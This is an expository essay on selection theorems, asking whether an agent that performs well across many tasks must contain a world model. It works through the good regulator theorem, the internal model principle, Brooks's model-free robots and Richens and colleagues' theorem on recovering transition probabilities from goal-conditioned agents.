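# Does Robust Performance Require a Learned System to Model Its World?

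## What it means for a performance requirement to select internal structure

A selection theorem shows that an agent that meets a performance requirement must have a certain property in its internal structure. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a trained neural network. Several selection theorems concern prediction. They show that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of tasks must carry information about how its surroundings respond to its actions.

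A thermostat can do its job by switching the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, with no record of the walls, the windows or the weather. A ship's navigator who may have to reach any of forty ports in any wind seems to need a map or an equivalent. Much of this difference comes from their tasks. If the thermostat must bring the room to 20 degrees by seven in the morning on the least fuel, two fixed switching points are not enough, because the right time to start heating depends on how fast the house warms. Conversely, a ferryman who crosses the same narrow river all day can steer for a white post on the far bank without a chart.

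### Terms and measures

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses actions based on what it has observed and its current goal. An *environment* consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. For example, if a boat at the mouth of a channel steers north, it reaches harbour with probability 0.8, and the current sweeps it back out with probability 0.2. These are the transition probabilities for steering north from the channel mouth. A navigator who steers north with probability 0.9 and otherwise waits is following a random policy.

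An agent has *full observation* if it sees the state itself, and *partial observation* if it sees only incomplete evidence about the state. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an entry in a Berkeley contest for explanatory writing, gives an example of each. A Pac-Man player needs only the current screen, but a cleaning robot that treats its camera image as the state of the room will be wrong if someone holds a photograph of another room in front of the lens. When the state is hidden, an agent can still keep a *belief state*, which is the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. Suppose the boat has entered one of two equally likely bays, A or B, and fog hides which one. A lookout sees rock with probability 0.9 in bay A and 0.3 in bay B. If the lookout sees rock, the probability that the boat is in bay A is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

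A *task family* is a set of tasks for judging the agent, with a weight for each task. For example, the tasks might be to reach each of ten harbours, each with weight 0.1. *Regret* measures how far the agent falls short of the best achievable performance on a task, and *normalised regret* expresses that shortfall as a fraction of the best. It is δ = 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V* is the best possible chance. An agent that reaches a harbour with probability 0.6, where the best policy manages 0.8, has δ = 0.25. An agent that manages 0.06 where the best is 0.08 also has δ = 0.25, because normalised regret puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale.

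A *worst-case* bound limits regret on every task in the family, while an *average* bound limits only the weighted mean. An agent that is perfect at nine of the ten harbours and fails completely at the tenth has an average regret of 0.1 and a worst-case regret of 1. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) state their main theorem with a worst-case bound, yet the agents they trained failed some goals completely while keeping a fairly low average. Average bounds therefore describe trained systems better, but constrain them less. A task with weight p can have a regret as high as the average divided by p, so an average of 0.1 allows total failure at any one of the ten harbours, while an average of 0.01 limits regret to 0.1 at each.

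"World model" is the loosest of these terms. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, generative video models and learned simulators among its current uses, and adds that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Biologists even describe the bacterium *E. coli* as having an internal model of its surroundings. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* that the cell stores a chemical trace of whether the sugar concentration has been rising or falling. It swims on while the concentration rises, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

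In the theorems, a world model is enough information to predict, within a stated error, what follows from each action in each situation. If the allowed error is 0.05, any estimate between 0.75 and 0.85 is accurate enough for the boat steering north. Richens and colleagues adopt a similar definition and distinguish a world model from a record of the present. For example, finding the positions of the pieces on a board in a network's activations does not show that the network can predict what a move will do.

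### Why sufficient does not mean necessary

In control theory, the belief state is a sufficient statistic for optimal control in a partially observed environment. Once an agent has the right probabilities for the hidden states, no further detail of the past improves its decisions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, traces this result to work by Sondik in 1971 and by Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998, and points out that it is constructive. It shows that one can build an optimal controller around a belief state, but leaves open whether a controller without one would do just as well.

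The foggy bays show how that can happen. Suppose the harbour is on the left in bay A and on the right in bay B, and the lookout sees sand whenever there is no rock. A controller with a belief state computes a probability for bay A of 0.75 after rock and 0.125 after sand, and turns left if the probability is above one half and right if it is below. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is the best any controller can do. A controller that follows a card with the two lines "rock: left" and "sand: right" succeeds just as often, though the card contains no probabilities.

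Suppose we widen the task family so that on some days the crew can hail a pilot who gets the boat home with probability 0.7, and on other days a better pilot who succeeds with probability 0.8. After a glimpse of rock, turning left succeeds with probability 0.75, so the best policy turns left on the first kind of day and hails the pilot on the second. Any policy with zero regret on both kinds of day must switch in this way, so anyone who observes it can infer that turning left after a glimpse of rock succeeds with probability between 0.7 and 0.8. Adding pilots with intermediate success rates would narrow that range. The policy must now contain this information, but it could do so in any form, including a longer card.

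How much internal structure a performance requirement forces depends on which tasks are tested and how much regret is allowed. After a glimpse of rock, hailing the weaker pilot by mistake gives a normalised regret of 1 − 0.7/0.75, or about 0.067, and ignoring the better one gives 1 − 0.75/0.8, or about 0.063. An examiner who tests only after rock and tolerates a regret of 0.07 would pass an agent that always hails the pilot, so a pass would not show that the agent had learned anything about rocks and bays. That agent would fail if the examiner also tested it after sand, because turning right then succeeds with probability 0.875 and hailing the weaker pilot gives a regret of 1 − 0.7/0.875, or 0.2. Attempts to prove that internal structure is necessary go back at least to the good regulator theorem of 1970, and every successful one has to specify the tasks and the tolerance. In Nayebi's view,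 no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

### Wentworth's programme

Wentworth called results of this general form "selection theorems". In *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), he asked for theorems about which "type signatures" of agents a selection process, such as natural selection, machine learning or commercial survival, will favour across a broad class of environments. In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. Wentworth extended the term to cover an agent's main components, the data structures that represent them, how the components connect to each other and to the environment, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. A selection theorem typically assumes part of this description and derives another part. It need not mention selection;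 a general fact about optimal agents would qualify.

His model case was the family of coherence theorems, which concern agents that take or refuse bets. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one. According to these theorems, any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility, meaning that the agent acts as if it had probabilities for the outcomes and a fixed scale of how much it values each. *Understanding Selection Theorems* illustrates a dominated strategy with a robot that prefers a polished floor when the floor is bare and a bare floor when it is polished. The robot applies and strips polish endlessly, so a designer who keeps the better prototype will discard it. The modest requirement that an agent waste nothing therefore yields a definite structure of probabilities and utilities.

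Wentworth thought the coherence theorems were a good illustration but a poor fit to real agents. They assume that the bets are already defined and usually, as he noted in the follow-up post *some existing selection theorems*, that gains and losses can be measured in a resource like money. They also tend to assume that an agent has no internal state, but a financial market's preferences can depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described a market whose traders together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and who trade with outsiders until they hold 150 of each. Whether they will then exchange the shares at one for one or two for one depends on the sequence of trades that got them there, because it determined which traders grew rich. Nobody can drain money from an ideal market of this kind, yet no single utility function describes it.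 DragonGod, who reviewed Wentworth's post on the forum LessWrong, also found the assumptions unrealistic and went further, doubting that "agent" is the right category for every powerful system, including base language models.

The phrase "equivalent to" is the larger gap for a question about internal structure. A coherence theorem constrains behaviour, but it does not imply that the agent contains a table of probabilities, any more than the card in the fog contains the number 0.75. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth named internal structure as the problem that interested him most, and asked whether evolved agents have separate parts for modelling the world, for goals and for search. He also expected the important results to come from something other than optimality, because selection has to find an optimum before it can settle there. Natural selection cannot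 reach an excellent design if all the designs close to it fail, and neither can gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. He therefore wanted theorems about *broad* optima, where small changes to the parameters reduce performance only slightly, and *robust* optima, where the same is true of small changes to the environment.

### Required, favoured, reached

Wentworth's distinction between what is optimal and what selection can find points to three claims that writers on this subject often conflate. Performance may *require* a structure, meaning that every policy with low enough regret on the task family has it. The structure may be *favoured* among policies that perform equally well. Or training may *reach* it, meaning that a particular learning procedure, on particular data, produces a policy that has it.

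A claim that performance requires a particular internal structure needs a proof, and one counterexample refutes it. The two-line card refutes the claim that a system must store probabilities, because it performs perfectly well without storing any. Finding a map in each of a thousand trained networks would not establish that a map is required, because another network might perform well without one.

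To show that a structure is favoured, we have to compare successful policies on how long a description each needs, how many settings of a network's parameters produce it, and how much its performance drops when those parameters change slightly. Suppose the crew may meet a hundred grades of pilot. One zero-regret policy lists a separate instruction for each grade, saying what to do after a glimpse of rock. Another stores the number 0.75 and compares it with the pilot's record. The two policies make the same choices, but the second is much shorter, so a preference for short policies favours the one with an explicit probability in it. With only two grades of pilot, the second policy has almost no advantage in length.

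Which internal structure a network learns in training is an experimental question. Researchers can train networks, read variables from their internal activations, alter those activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted, and repeat this with different data and starting points. Suppose the crew trains only with pilots who succeed 20 or 95 per cent of the time. An apprentice who learns to "hail anyone better than even" will make no mistakes in training after seeing rock, but will later hail the 70 per cent pilot when turning left would be better, because the training tasks never required a finer distinction.

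Only one step between these claims is automatic. If achieving a given level of regret requires a structure, and training achieves that level on the whole task family, then training has produced the structure. A structure favoured by every measure of simplicity may still not appear, because the selection process has to be able to find the better alternative, as Wentworth observed of dominated strategies in *some existing selection theorems*.

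### Brooks's case against models

The best-known argument that competent agents can do without world models comes from robotics. Early mobile robots, such as Shakey at the research institute SRI and the Cart at Stanford, sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned inside the model and then moved. They were extremely slow, even in static rooms arranged for them, and perception and model-building took up much of the computing time. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) drew on his own robots at MIT to argue for the opposite design principle, that "the world is its own best model." A robot that can sense its surroundings again has little need to remember them, and the new information will be up to date.

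His strongest example was Herbert, a robot that wandered around looking for drink cans and carried them back to where it had started. Herbert kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and its separate behaviours did not send each other messages. One behaviour found a can, drove the robot up to it and stopped. The arm controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for an empty hand and another for a full one. It picked up cans more than a hundred times and completed the whole errand in one final demonstration. Onlookers readily assumed that it planned paths and built maps. It did neither, so inferring internal structure from success alone can be wrong.

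Brooks objected to complete, central models built out of symbols, but he accepted partial ones and granted that more general navigation than Herbert's may sometimes require a map. His laboratory had built a robot that used one. Toto, the work of Maja Mataric, recorded the landmarks it passed in an office building and used the record to travel to whichever of them a higher layer of its control system selected. Toto used its map to reach many possible destinations, while Herbert had only one errand, and its programmers had written the information it needed about doors and turnings into its rules by hand. Two robots cannot show that the map was necessary, but they differ in the way the harbour example would lead one to expect.

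Richens and colleagues treat Brooks's view as the rival to their theorem, and concede that much of the recent evidence seems to favour him, since agents trained without an explicit model now generalise across many tasks. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because in their theorem, as in the extension in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the model is in the policy, the pattern of choices the agent makes across different goals. They say they draw no conclusion about whether the agent uses this model to plan. A robot built on Brooks's principles, with no explicitly stored map, could still have a model in this sense if it reached enough different goals reliably enough.

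## Early theorems that good control requires a model

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who designs a controller, for airport traffic or anything else, must make a model. They expected the same proof to show that a brain must model its surroundings.

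In Conant and Ashby's set-up, each state s of the system occurs with a fixed probability p(s). The regulator responds by choosing an action r with probability p(r|s), and the state and action together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds if the outcome is as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 bits if the same outcome always occurs and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. They preferred entropy to measuring the average error or checking whether the outcome falls in a set of good ones, because entropy also applies to outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

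Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. But an optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy, so in each state all the actions it uses must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep one of those actions and drop the others without changing the entropy. This gives a regulator with exactly one action for each state, which is a function h from states to actions.

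Conant and Ashby called this simplest optimal regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". They acknowledged that other regulators could do equally well without being models in this sense, but considered them unnecessarily complex. In their summary they go further and call the regulator isomorphic with the system, which ordinarily means that the two correspond one to one. The proof does not establish that, because h may assign the same action to many states.

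It may even assign the same action to all of them. Consider a dock with a gate, where the tide outside is high or low with equal probability. If the gate is open, the water in the dock follows the tide, and if it is shut, the water stays at one level. Leaving the gate open gives the water level an entropy of 1 bit. Opening it at half of the high tides and never at low tide gives the steady level three quarters of the time and an entropy of 0.81 bits. Keeping it shut gives 0 bits, so the optimal regulator is the constant function h(high) = h(low) = shut. A gate that had rusted shut would also satisfy the theorem, although nothing about it varies with the tide. Zero entropy does not establish good control either, since a pump that kept the dock permanently flooded would also achieve it.

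In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth identified the opposite fault. The theorem also counts a regulator as a model if it merely copies the system's state to its output, however complex the system is. The proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so it has nothing to infer. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the result correct but trivial. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), the original paper has been cited more than 1,700 times, and readers still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title. The rusted gate shows that it does not prove that claim on any ordinary meaning of "model".

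### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first made two smaller changes. The regulator now receives evidence x about the state instead of the state itself, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Its best action then depends only on the posterior, the probabilities of the states given the evidence. Two pieces of evidence with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator that treats them differently is needlessly complicated. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version that covers this case and also allows partly random outcomes. But the conclusion is still only that the simplest optimal regulator is *equivalent* to one that computes a posterior, as the two-line card in the fog was.

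The main repair gives the regulator a memory. It receives x, stores a summary m, and loses access to x. A second piece of information y then arrives and determines which decision the regulator faces, or in Wentworth's terms, which game it plays. The regulator must act on m and y alone.

Suppose a skipper reads the barometer in the evening and leaves a note for the mate. In the morning the mate learns the price of fish and uses the note and the price to decide whether to sail. Sailing into a storm does 100 pounds of damage, while staying in port loses the day's catch. If the probability of a storm is p, the mate should stay whenever the expected damage, 100p pounds, is more than the catch is worth. The barometer has three readings, which give storm probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

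If the catch is always worth 50 pounds, the mate should stay after either of the first two readings and sail after the third. The skipper only needs to write "stay" or "sail", so the note does not distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.6. With a single game, the skipper can store the decision instead of the evidence.

Now suppose the catch is worth 75 pounds on some mornings. The mate should still stay at home after the first reading, when the expected damage is 90, but should sail after the second, when it is 60. If the skipper wrote the same note for both readings, the mate would make the wrong decision after one of them, so the skipper needs three different notes. If the second price were 40 pounds instead, the skipper would not need the extra note, because the best decision after each reading would be the same as at 50.

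Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if, for any two pieces of evidence with different posteriors, at least one game has a different best strategy under each. If two posteriors differ, some y therefore requires different behaviour, and since the regulator acts only on the summary m and y, it must have stored different summaries. If two posteriors are the same, the best behaviour is the same for every y, so a regulator that stores as little as possible will store the same summary. The summary and the posterior therefore determine each other. The code used for the summaries is arbitrary, so the skipper could write A, B and C.

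Good performance requires the first step, keeping the information, but the second, storing it as a posterior, rests on a preference for storing less. A skipper who wrote down the raw barometer reading and the time of the observation would serve the mate perfectly well, though the note would contain more than the posterior.

Both steps also assume perfect play. Suppose two readings gave storm probabilities of 0.59 and 0.61. With a catch worth 60 pounds, it would be best to sail after the first reading and stay at home after the second. But a mate with the same note for both could stay at home each time and lose only 1 pound of expected value, after the first reading. A skipper who tolerates even a small error can therefore merge the two readings. Nayebi lists this reliance on exact optimality as one of the shortcomings of the classical results, and later theorems about memory replace it with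 a bound on regret.

A neural network fits the scheme if we take its training data as x, its weights as m and each new input as y. How much of the posterior the weights must hold depends on how varied those inputs are. Ordinary training does not strictly penalize storing information in the weights.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby focused on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance, and considered those that respond only to errors inferior. If a cow's brain reacts only to cooling blood, for instance, the cow can generate more heat only after its blood has cooled. Control engineers routinely build regulators that respond only to errors, and they proved a more precise theorem.

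*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) proved the principle for linear systems, in which the response to two disturbances together is the sum of the responses to each. Francis and Wonham proved it again in a better-known 1976 paper. The principle applies to a controller that drives the error to zero for every disturbance in some class, and still does so after small changes to the system's parameters. Such a controller must use feedback from the variable it regulates, and the feedback loop must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

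The simplest case is a heater that must hold a room at 20 degrees against a steady draught. Let x be the room's deviation from 20 degrees, u the heating and d the effect of the draught, and suppose that dx/dt = −x + u + d. A proportional controller sets u = −kx, so it heats harder the colder the room is. The temperature settles at x = d/(1 + k). With d = −10 and k = 4, the room stays 2 degrees too cold. Raising k to 99 reduces the error to 0.1 degrees, but no finite k removes it. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, writes that in general feedback alone can shrink the error, but only with high gain, meaning a violent reaction to small deviations.

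An integrator removes the error. It is a stored quantity w that accumulates the deviation x, so dw/dt = x. If the controller sets u = −4x − 5w, the room can settle only when w stops changing, which requires x = 0. At that point w = −2 and the heating is 10, which cancels the draught. If the draught weakens to −6, w moves to −1.2 and the error returns to zero. If the heater instead loses a fifth of its power while the draught stays at −10, w moves to −2.5 and the error again returns to zero. A fixed heating of 10 would also cancel the original draught, but it would leave the room 4 degrees too warm in the weaker draught and 2 degrees too cold with the weaker heater.

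To hold the error at zero, the heating must be 10 against one draught and 6 against the other, but the controller's only input is the error, which is zero in both cases. The controller therefore needs an internal state, such as w, that can stay at any of a range of values while the input is zero. An integrator has such a state, because dw/dt = 0 whenever x = 0. A constant draught obeys the same equation, dd/dt = 0, and this shared equation is the internal model. To cancel a disturbance that varies as a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

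This argument works only if the room must reach its target exactly. If the room may be 0.1 degrees off, the proportional controller with k = 99 is good enough without an integrator. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, makes the same point about the on/off thermostat, which has no integrator and keeps the temperature cycling within a band. Standard derivations also assume that the controller stops responding to the room once the error is zero, but Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that a controller that has to stay within a margin despite noise must keep responding.

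The conclusion is general for linear systems because engineers can break a disturbance into persistent components, such as a constant and a sine wave, and show that a controller must be able to generate each of them. In nonlinear systems the components can interact, and Ruffini notes that no equally complete theorem is available. Existing results for nonlinear systems add conditions and usually guarantee regulation only for a limited range of starting states.

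Sontag (2002), in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, proved one nonlinear version, for systems whose output responds to sudden changes in the input. Some such condition is needed because a system whose output is always zero rejects every disturbance but contains no model. Sontag had biology in mind and applied the idea to a published model of *E. coli*, in which the total concentration of receptors changes at a rate equal to the difference between their resting and current activity. The total is therefore an integrator, which lets the cell adapt to any constant level of the chemical it senses.

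These internal models are limited and need not be world models. The heater's integrator amounts to a prediction that the draught will stay as it is, but it does not predict what more heating would do. Ruffini explains that the principle requires a copy of whatever generates the disturbance, but no model of the room beyond what the designer needs to keep the system stable.

### Later restatements and what they concede

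Wonham's 2018 version does not assume linearity and uses only sets and functions. It shows that the controller reproduces the outside world's dynamics while regulation is perfect. But it assumes that the whole system always ends up in a set of states that match the outside world's states one to one, and that the controller is in a different state for each. Baltieri and colleagues find the one-to-one assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they can show only that the controller models the combined system of world, plant and controller. They also show that such a controller can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner, though one whose beliefs change over time but never in response to what it observes.

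*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses far weaker assumptions, but drops the idea that a model belongs to the controller alone. An observer decides which pairs of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty collection of good pairs that the system never leaves once it has entered. For each agent state, the observer lists the environment states paired with it in the collection, and treats the list as the agent's belief about which state the environment might be in. Since the system never leaves the collection, the environment's next state is always on the list for the agent's next state, and the beliefs update consistently.

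This holds for every good regulator in a deterministic setting, with no appeal to simplicity. But the beliefs are just the collection written in another form, so the theorem applies to a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial, unlike that of a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. They leave open how to measure the difference, which is the question that matters for learning what a controller contains.

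Ruffini defines a model as information that the regulator and the world share. The complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose switching on the regulator reduces the complexity of the system's output by Δ bits, and knowing the regulator saves M bits in describing the world. Ruffini assumes a prior under which each extra bit halves a program's probability. Given the output, the probability of a particular pair of world and regulator is then at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). If Δ is 20 and M is 5, this is about 1 in 33,000, times the constant. A model is therefore necessary only in a probabilistic sense, which depends on the prior. The bound also applies to each pair separately, so many pairs that share little information could together have a substantial probability. No algorithm can compute complexity exactly, so in practice it has to be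 estimated with a compression program. By this definition even the on/off thermostat has a model, since its switching rule reflects the fact that heating warms the room.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) show in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, a nearly optimal agent must have different memories in each when it gets there. They concede that this does not show that the agent's memory contains the environment's dynamics. To recover the dynamics, they add goals that each test one prediction about the next state, and assume that the agent's memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would serve those goals.

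Those extra goals play the same role as the changing price of fish. Each additional price at which the mate chooses correctly can narrow the possible range for the probability of a storm, as with the pilots in the foggy bays. If the catch could be worth any whole number of pounds from 1 to 99, that range would be only 0.01 wide. The weather and the barometer are the same in both cases, but the note has to serve many more decisions. Richens and colleagues similarly use a variety of goals to recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices. Variety also supports Conant and Ashby's claim about the brain better than their own proof did, because an animal has to use the same memory of where it has been to find food, avoid predators and get home.

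## What success at many goals reveals about a fully visible world

The examples of the pilots in the foggy bays and the changing price of fish reveal a probability by comparing an uncertain event with something of known value. Richens and colleagues found a way to do this without the known value, by asking the agent to bet on how often an event will happen in a series of attempts. If the agent is competent, its bets reveal how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

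### The agent and its goals

Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the state directly. Its policy is *goal-conditioned*, meaning it takes a goal as input along with the history so far, and deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same action. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent works or how it was trained.

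Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A basic goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of basic goals is also a goal, and so is a choice between sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or clean the living room before the kitchen and then return. The *depth* of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence, so this robot's goal has a depth of three.

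An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if its normalised regret is at most δ on every goal of that depth or less. Theorem 1 states that for any n above 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

### From bets to probabilities

In the earlier example, the boat at the mouth of the channel reaches harbour with probability 0.8 when it steers north. Suppose the crew must make ten attempts, returning to the mouth after each one, and their first move commits them to a bet. They succeed if *at most* k of the ten attempts reach harbour when they start by steering north, or if *more than* k do when they start by waiting.

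After the opening move, the crew can do nothing to improve their chances, because every attempt is the same action in the same state. Having to return to the mouth doesn't reduce their chances either, because they can always get back eventually and the goal has no deadline. Their probability of success therefore depends only on k and on the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes in ten independent attempts.

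If each of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than" when k is 7 and on "at most" when k is 8. An observer who raises k one step at a time from 0 will see the agent switch at 8, the median number of successes. Dividing 8 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.8. The switch shows only that the probability lies between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more attempts would narrow that range. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one to steer north from the mouth and one to reach or miss the harbour. With the opening move, a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51.

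An imperfect agent can make the worse bet only when the two bets are close. With a failure rate of δ, it can choose the less likely option only if that option's probability is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.47 for δ = 0.1. The bets at k = 7 and k = 8 are not that close, so the agent must still switch at 8. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, must make its first switch between 75 and 85 when there are 100 attempts. To get a bound that holds for every P, n and δ, Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random count falls far from its mean.

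For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at depth n = 51 and 0.033 at n = 501, so making the goals ten times deeper only cuts the bound to about a third. When δ is small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster than the formula suggests, because it is the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n.

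The bound is weak for rare events. If the current wrecks the boat with probability 0.01, the allowed error at depth 51 is 0.021, more than twice that probability. An agent could meet the performance requirement at that depth while treating a wreck as impossible.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on records of random wandering that ran from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The goals offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

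For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50, and 0.031 at depth 200 and beyond. For agents with only 500 steps, it was 0.171 at depth 10 and levelled off at 0.155.

At every depth and every length of training, the agents failed some goals completely, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The recovery could still work because a small error in an agent's estimate can cause near-total failure on a goal. Suppose an event has probability 0.5 but the agent estimates 0.46. If it must choose between 50 successes in a row and 60 failures in a row, it will choose the failures. They are 1,024 times less likely, so its normalised regret on that goal is 0.999, although its estimate is off by only 0.04. A guarantee for agents like these would have to be based on average regret.

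The agents in the experiment had models by design, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its record and planned with the estimates. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, so its success shows that one can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. The experiment did not test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one. The levelling-off probably reflects errors in the agents' estimates, since deeper goals can reveal those estimates more precisely but cannot correct them.

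### Agents that pursue only the next step

The formula gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. Even if an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes is optimal for every goal about the next state, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability.

Suppose the crew want to be in harbour at the next step and can either steer north or wait for the current to carry them in. They will steer north if it has a 0.8 chance of success and waiting has a 0.3 chance, but also if the chances are 0.51 and 0.5. Their choice shows which action is better, but not how likely either is to succeed. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effect, so every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

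The immediate goals in Theorem 2 include no known probabilities for comparison, like the pilots' success rates. Deeper goals provide them through repetition. Arithmetic alone shows that more than seven successes in ten attempts is a better bet than seven or fewer only if the chance of success on each attempt is above about 0.74.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes therefore does not need a world model, if that means probabilities with a stated error. It still needs to know which action is best for each goal in each state, which is also information about the environment.

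### Random policies and simpler goals

The crew can hedge by using a random policy. If they toss a coin for their opening move, they succeed with probability one half whatever k is. The best policy succeeds with probability at most 1, so the crew's failure rate never exceeds one half, and their behaviour reveals nothing about the channel.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes proves that any failure rate δ below one half rules out such hedging. The agent must favour the likelier option whenever its probability exceeds one half by more than δ/(2(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.2, the threshold is a probability of 0.625. In the boat's ten attempts, "more than seven" has probability 0.678, so the agent must favour it. "At most eight" has probability 0.624, just below the threshold, so the agent may switch at either 8 or 9. A deterministic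 agent with the same failure rate would have to switch at 8.

The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.19 with 25 attempts and 0.046 with 250, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for deterministic agents. The observer must also know how often the agent makes each opening move, which requires asking the same question many times.

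Cifuentes also reduces the set of goals. Written out in full, the bet on 25 attempts lists every possible order of successes and failures, which is more than 33 million sequences. Cifuentes replaces it with goals that have only two alternatives, r successes in a row or s failures in a row, much like those in the experiment. If p is the chance of a success and a perfect agent chooses the successes, then p^r must be at least (1 − p)^s. By varying r, the observer can estimate p with an error that shrinks like (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n. The proof covers deterministic policies with a failure rate below one half.

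These goals are simpler to state but much harder to achieve. At even odds, the best policy achieves 50 successes in a row about once in 10¹⁵ tries. In the original goals, one of the two options always has a probability of at least one half. A bound on normalised regret is very strict when both options are almost impossible, because a small error in the agent's estimate can make the worse option look better by a factor of thousands. This is why so few goals reveal so much. Successes are also too rare for anyone to check the agent's failure rate on these goals by counting them.

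### How much a single reward reveals

Most systems do not have to pursue every goal expressible in a temporal logic. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study the opposite extreme, an agent that maximises one fixed reward, such as the number of hours spent in harbour. They ask how much an observer who knows nothing about the environment would learn about it from seeing the optimal policy.

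The policies are deterministic and have no memory, so each one assigns one of m actions to each of n states, which gives mⁿ possible policies. The observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible environments. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, because a tie requires an exact coincidence between probabilities.

Harwood and colleagues then show that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. For any two policies, they swap the transition probabilities of the two chosen actions in every state where the policies disagree. The second policy then does what the first did before the swap, so an environment where the first was optimal becomes one where the second is. The swap does not change the volume of any set of environments, so the two shares are equal. Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ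 of their original volume, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy for one reward provides at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full description of the environment has 1,900 free parameters, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 outcome probabilities that must add up to 1. One bit halves the volume of possible environments, so halving the uncertainty about every parameter would take roughly 1,900 bits. The optimal policy for each additional reward could add at most another 46 bits, so an observer would need optimal policies for at least 41 different rewards to reach 1,900.

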